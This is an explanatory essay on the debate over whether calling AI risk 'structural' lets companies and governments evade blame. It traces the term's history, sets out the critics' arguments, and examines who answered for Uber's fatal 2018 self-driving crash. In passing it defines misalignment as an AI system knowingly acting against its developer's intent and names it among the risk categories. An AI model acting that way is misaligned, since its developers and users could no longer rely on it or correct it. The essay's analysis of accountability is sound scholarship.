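# Does calling AI risk "structural" let companies and governments off the hook?

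## What does it mean to call an AI risk structural?

In AI governance, a structural risk is one that arises from how a technology changes incentives and the conditions around it, or from how these shape its use, rather than from one user's malice or one system's malfunction. For example, a developer creates structural risk when it cuts testing short because a rival is about to release a similar product. Nobody at either company wishes anyone harm, but the public gets a less reliable product than both companies know how to make.

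Critics say that describing AI harm as "structural" excuses the firms and governments that chose to cause or allow it. Defenders reply that without a structural diagnosis, nobody can explain why replacing or shaming one actor often leaves the risk unchanged. They disagree partly because the word has been used in different ways. Some writers have used it for a way of looking at any risk, others for a class of risks, and a few have come close to using it to mean that nobody is at fault.

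### Misuse, accident and the article of 2019

By the late 2010s, most writers on the dangers of AI sorted them into two groups. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking videos to disrupt politics or using small drones as moving bombs. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when, for instance, designers give a machine-learning system the wrong objective. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

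Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote the article for people drafting the first wave of national AI policies and published it that February on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

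They first argue that the two older views focus on "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates there too, with ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culpable individuals to deter others. But the chain that leads to a harm is often much longer, which gives policymakers more places to intervene.

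One link they had in mind is the technology's effect on the situation around it. A technology can create danger even when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. They illustrated this with the disputed theory that railway timetables helped cause the First World War. To spot such effects in AI, they proposed asking whether the technology makes defence hard to tell from attack, whether it creates a trade-off between private gain and public harm or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition look more like a winner-takes-all contest.

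Someone who thinks about misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and someone who thinks about accidents asks how to make an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Both expect the danger to shrink if one agent behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assumed that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same, and most of the later argument depends on this assumption. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their examples support the assumption but don't show how common such situations are.

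The avalanche analogy illustrates the causal point well but the moral point poorly. Nobody decides how steep a mountain is, but legislatures, investors and companies decide much of the rules and rewards that make up an incentive. A reader who takes the analogy too literally will overlook them.

If one actor's restraint changes little, it makes sense to try to shift everyone's behaviour together, so the article ends with collective norms and institutions. Social scientists would call the underlying difficulty a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not restraining itself, though all would do better if everyone showed restraint. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that this is hard to solve. Nations or firms would have to define the problem in the same way, agree which conduct is out of bounds, be able to detect breaches, and have enough political power to punish violators.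 Punishment, which they had listed among the measures aimed at the last step, is therefore also a condition for collective rules to work. As evidence that rivals can sometimes cooperate in this way, they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Taking a structural perspective means asking what a situation pushes any actor to do, as well as what one actor did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished between asking how AI changes the situation actors face and asking how that situation shapes the way they develop and use AI.

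They first asked whether AI could shift political, social and economic conditions so that even competent and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Their clearest case was nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack as long as it can strike back after absorbing one, which strategists call a secure second strike. AI that collects and processes data faster might let a rival track the submarines and missiles this ability depends on. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if its aims were wholly defensive. AI would have raised the risk of such a war even if no AI system was used in the fighting. They added that it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was.

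Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how existing conditions shape AI, using market pressure as their example. Staff who fear for their project at a firm under competitive pressure may accept a danger that they would otherwise reject, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe interpreted Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. An inquiry that examined only the car would recommend better engineering. They thought that more and better engineers might have helped, but that similar trade-offs would recur unless somebody also changed the pressures. They saw similar competitive pressure between states. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, had said that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the speed of their machines.

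### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that analysts should "complement" their work on misuse and accidents with a structural perspective, not replace it. They noted in passing that outcomes such as the erosion of privacy could also be malicious.

They also saw a role for law. They explained that legislatures, agencies and courts reduce structural pressure within a country by creating regulation and specifying legal liability in ways that all actors know about. The biggest obstacle they saw was that regulators tend to lack resources and competence. In the article, liability is a structural remedy because a company that expects to pay for harm has different incentives before any harm occurs.

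Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote a good deal about how bad outcomes can come about "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them to", but almost nothing about whether anyone deserves blame for them. People are often to blame for things they never wanted, so a lack of intention does not settle the question. The article does not excuse companies, but it is little help in holding them to account for what they have already done.

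### From a way of looking to a class of risks

"Structural" began as a perspective that could be applied to any AI risk, but it soon became a category of risks that someone can count, rank or hand to another department. The last paragraph of the 2019 article already refers to "structural risks" as though they were a distinct kind of risk. Within months, slides by Dafoe (2019) titled "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" set structural sources of risk beside accidents and misuse. Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) has a passage headed "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks", and a February 2022 talk, *How could AI governance go wrong?*, sorted the whole field in the same way. By the end of that year, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on European law, had cited the 2019 article for the third item in a list of risks that organisations need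 to manage.

In 2022, Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI, working with Jess Whittlestone, published *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post arguing that structure is primarily a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. It describes structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. Since anyone can look for such incentives behind a misuse or an accident, Clarke thought it made no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural. One can, however, ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help.

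He still found categories useful and described two. The first is AI risks with structural causes, as when researchers seeking a reputation spread models that other people then misuse. The second is risks that don't look like AI risks but to which AI contributes, such as nuclear war. He warned that both categories overlap with misuse and accident, and that a category defined by how important structural causes are would have vague boundaries.

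A reader commented on Clarke's post that one of his examples, a decision to put appearances before safety, was hardly just an accident. Clarke agreed and said he now thought the scheme mostly introduced needless abstraction. In his view, things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, often in "a complicated mixture of all three". Each risk could be named after the dominant factor, but he thought it unclear how anyone would measure which one dominates. This later view is more useful for accountability because it allows a harm to have both a structural cause and a guilty party.

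Clarke's advice did not prevail. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommended Clarke's post as a primer but also judged that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, the sort of estimate Clarke had advised against. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, applied the label "A Structural AI Risk" to a single danger that grows out of the misuse of AI tools.

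The fullest definition came from Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised May 2025). Kilian defined structural risks as the dynamics, including incentives, chains of events and imbalances of power, that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. He sorted them by what comes first. Sometimes a social condition precedes the danger, as when a race between competitors leads one of them to release an untested model. Sometimes the AI system comes first, as with the algorithms that select what people see on social media. Sometimes each feeds the other in a loop. Kilian admitted that this sorting is a chicken-and-egg problem. He also called structural risks a distinct category while holding that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. These two claims are in tension, because if nearly every risk belongs to the category, calling a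 risk structural gives a regulator very little information.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), including Dafoe, divided the severe dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks) into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent the harm. This is close to the 2019 avalanche test. An overview figure in the paper describes structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault".

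Shah and colleagues stated that their four areas were not a categorisation, but a few paragraphs later they described structural risks as "a much bigger category" and put them outside the scope of the paper. This was reasonable, because the paper is about technical methods, and structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply alone. Still, a company can leave a category of risks to others, whereas it cannot set aside the question of how its own incentives affect the misuse and misalignment it does work on. The 2022 paper on the European AI Act had instead counted structural risks among those that developers and deployers must manage.

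Usage of the term has not settled since. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) ties structural risks to the type of institution that governs a system. Where corporate thinking dominates, for example, the risks are monopolistic practices and the priority of shareholders, which lead to inequality. This version traces the risk to organisational decisions, so it remains clear who the decision-makers are. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues instead that AI organisations may be structurally predisposed to drift toward failure, "not through negligence or malice" but through dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters, and that they can drift even while completing every safety procedure.

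### Causing a harm, being to blame for it, having a duty to fix it

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that an actor caused a harm, is to blame for it, or has a duty to prevent similar harm in the future. Suppose a skier crosses a steep slope and starts an avalanche that buries a road. He caused it, in the sense that the snow would have stayed in place that day without him. Whether he is to blame depends on other facts, such as whether he had seen the warning signs and could have taken another route. The duty to protect the road next winter may fall on the highway authority because it has the money and legal power to build barriers, even though it did not start the avalanche and may have done nothing wrong.

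The 2019 structural claim concerns the first of these relations. The claim is that a change in one actor's conduct would often have left the level of risk about the same. A person, firm or government is culpable for a harm if others can rightly blame it because it knew or should have known, and could have acted otherwise. Evidence that the risk would have persisted without a given company does not show what the company knew or what choices it had. Shah and colleagues move from harms that no single change would have prevented to harms where no single agent is at fault, and the second description needs its own argument. It could mean that the fault lies with several agents, but many readers will take "no single agent is at fault" to mean that nobody is.

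Lawyers grade fault by what someone intended or knew. A comment under Clarke's post lists the grades from most to least serious: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of the side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and an accident nobody could have expected. Incentives are not part of this scale. A developer that knows haste may hurt people, and hurries because a rival is hurrying, is reckless by this measure, although the pressure may well affect how harshly others judge it. The scale also poses a problem for the thesis of *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. If historians can already describe how organisations drift into disaster, an AI company that repeats the pattern will find it hard to claim that it could not have known, and on the lawyers' scale that is negligence.

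A duty to fix can exist without either of the other two relations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which gathers expert judgements over successive rounds, with 272 participants from around the world. For most risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They were judging who should address each risk, not who had caused it, so an official who quoted their answers as proof of guilt would be misusing them. The study also found that these actors have "structural reasons not to act" without outside constraints, because competition works against precaution while the harm falls on users and the wider public. It lists regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as instruments that could change this. The first two were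 already in the 2019 article.

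## What is the objection, and who makes it?

The accountability objection is that structural descriptions of AI risk excuse companies and governments. Some critics say structural language hides who acted, and others say it gets the causes wrong. Some suspect the motives of the people who use it, and others dislike the remedies it leads to. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. For example, a company might accurately describe the competitive pressure it faces, but do so only to avoid a lawsuit.

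### The wording hides who acted

The argument about language is that structural descriptions lead the public to blame firms and governments less than they deserve. Its premises are that readers blame an actor less when a description leaves that actor out, and that structural descriptions do leave actors out, because the subjects of their sentences are races, pressures and dynamics. The extreme case is an agentless description, such as "jobs were lost to AI", which reports a harm without naming who caused it. Psychologists have run experiments on the first premise.

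An early exchange on this point took place under a January 2023 post by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, who objected to dividing the catastrophic risks of AI into accidents and misuse. He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who researched, developed and deployed the technology, because it makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable. Some of them would almost certainly have known better, he wrote, and good intentions would be no excuse. He objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He thought structural risk was a crucial part of explaining how such a catastrophe would happen.

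Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, commented that the words had the opposite connotations for him. He thought "accident" comes closer to an accusation when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him more as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but he still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that without it, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

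Shah was reporting how the word sounds, not claiming that structural risks are blameless. But two years later, Shah and colleagues described structural risks in their paper's overview figure as harms where "no single agent is at fault", which comes close to the impression he had warned about.

The other commenters disagreed about how ordinary readers hear the two words. Olivier Coutu wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up "accident" because it suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes answered that a presidential commission had investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned a lot of blame. When someone proposed "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who did not feel reckless at work would decide he was off the hook. If Bensinger is right, even an accusing word can help people excuse themselves. But these were the intuitions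 of a few people who already thought a lot about AI risk, so they are weak evidence about the public.

The complaint about wording applies to part of the 2019 article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, and they explain why. Their list of AI's possible social effects is vaguer. They write that workers may lose their jobs "if AI makes it increasingly attractive to substitute capital for labor", but don't mention employers. They also write that privacy erodes because AI makes data easier to collect and sell, but don't mention who collects it. They could have named employers and data companies without weakening their argument.

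### The causal story is false

A second group of critics disputes the structural explanation itself. The 2019 article assumes that one actor's restraint often changes little. These critics hold that a few identifiable firms and governments make the decisions that matter in AI and could have decided differently. If so, they conclude, the harm depends on those decisions, and it is false to present it as the product of a situation.

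The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published an early statement of this view on 31 March 2023. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, known for the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, wrote it in reply to an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, had published the letter three days earlier, asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter referred to adapting to the disruption that AI would cause. Gebru and her co-authors replied that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and gave examples that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and mass data theft. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was not a preordained path but "a set of decisions driven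 by the profit motive".

They also objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds, arguing that it makes people think the system itself acts, when accountability belongs with its builders. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold builders accountable for what their products generate.

The letter was a slightly odd target, since it asked developers to stop doing something. The statement is also more compatible with structural thinking than it first appears. If profit drives the decisions, then incentives are part of the explanation, and those decisions can still make up a race. Gebru and her co-authors reject the idea that the outcome was inevitable, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe never claimed that it was.

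Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) made the causal argument in more detail in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They listed the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that the list had barely changed in two years. They described the pursuit of ever larger models as a choice. Around 2012 it became clear that more data and computing power would improve existing algorithms, and the big technology firms moved quickly to protect their advantage in both. They argued that other paths were open, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched leading American models at a much smaller scale. They also blamed the US government, which they said had acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate.

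This is good evidence that a small number of firms made choices and had alternatives. It does not show that the risk would have fallen if one of them had chosen differently, because the others might have taken its customers. But if one of six leading developers slows down, the other five will notice and the pressure on them may ease, whereas one driver who stays at home makes no difference to a traffic jam. The 2019 assumption is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for a market with thousands of small firms, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe only claimed that it held in "many situations".

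The causal objection applies better to a paper written later in 2019. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019), written at the London company Cervest, described systemic effects of AI that "cannot be traced to individual actions". It cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for this, but their earlier article makes no such claim. Even if changing one action would not have lowered the risk, the harm may still be traceable to people's actions. If ten factories poison a river, closing one may not save the fish, but an inspector can still trace the poison to all ten.

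The harms in Schim van der Loeff and colleagues' own examples are easier to trace to particular people and organisations than they suggest. One example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which centred on the illegal sharing of personal data. They argued that nobody could be held accountable for the wider damage that AI-targeted political messages do to democracy, because its causes are structural. But campaigns pay for such messages, platforms deliver them, and legislatures decide whether this is legal. They also imagined an AI service that predicts a 20 per cent fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Growers might then hoard their supplies, and a powerful country might seize a neighbour's land, but somebody acts at each step. They proposed that the company running the service should share its forecasts only with appropriate parties, not with the highest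 bidder, which means that the company has a choice too.

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues called it necessary to hold individual actors accountable. They wanted Google to face legal consequences for releasing a biased algorithm, and they asked for liability laws and independent regulators, so it would be unfair to call their paper an excuse for industry. But in a few sentences they go from saying that the causes are complicated to saying that nobody can be held accountable, and that is the problem.

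### The story suits the people it excuses

Some critics care less about whether the structural explanation is true than about who gives it. They argue that firms and governments benefit when the public believes that nobody could have acted differently, and that they promote this belief, especially when somebody proposes to regulate them. These critics conclude that structural explanations from interested parties deserve suspicion, and that they delay accountability even when they are partly accurate.

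Most of the evidence comes from Brennan and colleagues, who found that since the mid-2010s mainly people with a stake in the industry had invoked an AI arms race between the United States and China to resist regulation. They used this argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Brennan and colleagues thought that talk of artificial general intelligence worked similarly. It adds the claim that if one company doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. More recently, Brennan and colleagues argued, politicians had also used the supposed race to justify subsidies and direct investment.

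Brennan and colleagues show when people used the argument, but they don't show that the bills failed because of it. The idea of a race also hasn't always helped the industry. The same rivalry led Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips, which Brennan and colleagues say left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". An explanation can also be true even if someone benefits from it, since a firm under real competitive pressure has reason to publicize that pressure. The suspicion is most useful when a company cites its rivals while weakening its own promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 over its pledge to pause.

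Little of this applies to the 2019 article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thanks to OpenAI for institutional support might look suspicious, but they also complained that regulators lacked resources and competence, which would be strange for anyone trying to protect the industry from regulation.

### The remedies are too far away

The last argument is that a structural diagnosis, even if it is correct about the causes, can deprive victims of remedies within their reach. Campaigners and officials have limited time and money, and the diagnosis leads them to pursue treaties and new international institutions, which may take decades or never arrive. Meanwhile, courts and regulators can already act against particular companies.

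Zwetsloot and Dafoe invite this criticism when they write that coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Both successes they cite are treaties. But they saw treaties as a response to competition between countries, and within a country they looked to legislatures, agencies and courts. The criticism therefore applies more to the article's emphasis than to its advice. It applies more strongly to later work that treats structural risks as other people's responsibility. Shah and colleagues left these risks out of their paper, although they added that better alignment techniques would help governments by letting them require AI models to follow loosely worded standards.

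The argument assumes that attention to one remedy comes at the expense of another. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites studies of the climate debate that support this assumption. They suggest that stories about individuals and stories about systems often crowd each other out, because policy debates can cover only so much. The paper uses this finding to defend talk about systems. If the paper is right, a campaign against one guilty company could also distract people from the rules that every company works under.

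Suing a single company can also be a way to seek structural change. Brennan and colleagues praised the antitrust cases in which the US government proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. At the time, the Justice Department was seeking the breakup of Google's advertising technology business and the sale of its Chrome browser. Antitrust lawyers call such measures structural remedies because they change how a market is organised.

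### Two meanings of "structural"

In the 2019 article, "structural" refers to incentives that act on interchangeable players. If the managers of one AI company resigned, their successors would face the same rivals and investors, and would probably behave in much the same way. Many critics of the industry, like antitrust lawyers, use "structural" to mean that a few companies, which are not interchangeable with the rest, have too much power because they control the computing infrastructure, data and routes to customers that everyone else needs.

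Brennan and colleagues are structural thinkers of this kind. They thought the usefulness of ChatGPT mattered less than whether it is good for society that OpenAI has unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's monopoly and the technology industry's business model. They warned that anyone who sees the industry as just a collection of firms will miss some of the sources of its power. They explained corporate behaviour partly by incentives, such as the pressure to reward shareholders, but they also described how the leading firms created and protected those conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mentioned monopoly too, but as something that might happen if AI gave large firms an advantage. Brennan and colleagues thought it happened because large firms chose to pursue scale.

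In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, describes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to her race or gender. He calls this "structural harm". The software has no ordinary bug and has not been hacked, and she may never find out what happened because the system gives no reasons. He worries that companies could pass off such a system as "safe" because the harm is invisible. His other examples include racist predictive policing and gig-work pay that an algorithm sets to maximise the platform's profits, and he calls these systems "intentionally harmful". In his view, a harm can be both structural and deliberate, a combination that philosophers have examined more closely.

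Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, contrast two ways of talking about chatbots that behave like people. People who talk about safety treat the harms as malfunctions or user errors and offer technical fixes and warnings, while those who talk about accountability treat them as structural issues that call for outside regulation. The human-like features that encourage attachment also help companies extract more value from each conversation, so the structural explanation is the one that points to the company's motive.

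Calling AI risk "structural" makes a company look less guilty if the word means that any firm would have done the same, but more guilty if it means that the company is one of a few that have shaped the market in their own interest. Both can be true of the same company. OpenAI, for example, faces competitive pressure from Google and also puts pressure on Google. A critic who rejected all structural explanations would have to give up much of the case against the large technology companies.

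### Other words can excuse firms too

The defenders first reply that the alternatives to "structural" can also let companies off the hook. Krueger had made this complaint about "accident". Even individual responsibility can serve as an excuse, depending on which individual gets the blame.

Maitra and colleagues argued that the blame often falls on users. Their examples include fans criticising Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, proposals to put carbon labels on AI products so that users can choose efficient ones, and calls for people to save energy by being less polite to chatbots. Companies also use disclaimers to shift responsibility to users. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, yet according to a study they cite, AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. The companion apps Character.ai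 and Replika also warn users about their limits. Maitra and colleagues asked why teenagers had free access to apps so misleading that they needed such warnings.

They responded by demanding "structural remedies", meaning measures like compensation, product recalls and new legislation. Many people would call this holding a company to account, since a court has to order somebody to pay compensation and a recall needs a manufacturer.

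The reply is a good reason to doubt that avoiding the word "structural" would make companies more accountable. A journalist who stopped writing about competitive pressure might write about careless users instead. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a structural explanation can excuse a company even if a story about careless users would excuse it too. The two excuses can also support each other, as when a company says that competition forced it to release a product early and that customers should have read the warning.

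Users are sometimes at fault. Maitra and colleagues accepted that courts were right to punish lawyers who cited fake cases generated by AI, because lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources. But they denied that such cases justify companies and governments relaxing safety measures and leaving the burden on users.

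## Who answered for the harm in the examples the idea was built on?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the structural perspective with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Investigators and prosecutors have examined the crash, and historians have argued about the war for a century, so it is possible to check who was blamed in each case and whether a structural explanation affected that.

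### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo under the control of an experimental automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added. Rafaela Vasquez, an operator Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

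In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
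| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
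| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected the danger, the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than Uber allowed.

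Uber had designed the software to wait one second in such an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within Uber's limit still could not prevent a collision after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound an alarm, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

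The Volvo also had its own emergency brakes, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

### What Uber decided, and what it knew

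Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

Uber gave the NTSB technical reasons. Uber and Volvo both said their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the Volvo's brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

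These explanations are compatible, since a team in a hurry may switch off a system that a team with more time would repair. Uber did find a repair after the crash. By December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so the Volvo's brakes could stay on. But the NTSB did not trace the original decision to the chief executive, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on a second-hand account for that part of the story.

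They left out a decision for which there is better evidence of a commercial motive. Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, it installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to do her job. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

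Much of the NTSB's evidence concerns what Uber knew. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they routinely met such people on the road. Uber's software still did not account for them. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times under automated control and earned a reward for her performance.

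Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience in safety management.

On this evidence, Uber was culpable. It had caught operators using phones in the months before the crash, and after the crash it was able to make the car safer within nine months.

The evidence also fits badly with the assumption that changing one actor's behaviour would have left the risk about the same. Uber could probably have prevented this death without its competitors' help, by keeping a second operator or making the Volvo's brakes work alongside its own system. Other companies might have kept taking similar risks, so the assumption may be true of the industry as a whole. But if Cruise faced the same market and paid for two operators, competitive pressure did not make Uber's choices inevitable.

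### What the investigators found

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

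It then listed three contributing failings at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had not supervised automated testing sufficiently.

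Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked developers for safety reports but did not require them or assess the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted safety reports, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

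The NTSB said which decisions Uber had made and how each had raised the risk, though it named no manager and used phrases like "inadequate safety culture", which leave out who was responsible. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement objecting to the word "accident" because the crash had been predictable and avoidable. Krueger made the same complaint about AI catastrophes a few years later.

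The fullest public account of Uber's choices came from the NTSB, which had no power to hold the company responsible for them. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Who the law reached

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because they had a conflict of interest from working with Uber on a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". This was three weeks after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and eight months before the NTSB's report. She returned the case to Maricopa County for further review of possible charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

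The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that Polk did not explain why she had cleared Uber. She did not mention competition or incentives in her letter, so the case is not evidence that a structural explanation persuaded a prosecutor to spare a company.

Vasquez's case lasted much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the court could reclassify her crime as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

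Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune, so their claim never reached a trial where a court could have ruled on the company's conduct. The governor of Arizona suspended Uber's testing there, and when the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it limited itself to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. But according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), in 2020, the same year that Vasquez faced a homicide charge, Uber announced it was selling its self-driving unit for $4 billion.

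### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, studied several well-known accidents and how the media covered them. She used the term for cases where people wrongly blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, and the technology's reputation survives. A column in The Observer applied the idea to Uber's operator, alongside the staff of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France flight.

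Vasquez fits the idea only partly. She could have braked at any time, and she chose to watch a television show while the car drove itself through a city at night. It was fair to hold her responsible for that. But she had no control over whether Uber gave her a colleague, checked its recordings or warned her when the software held back the brakes. The NTSB noted that research consistently finds humans very poor at monitoring automation for failures, yet Uber relied mainly on this kind of monitoring to prevent collisions. Uber deserved some of the blame too, but no criminal court ever considered its share.

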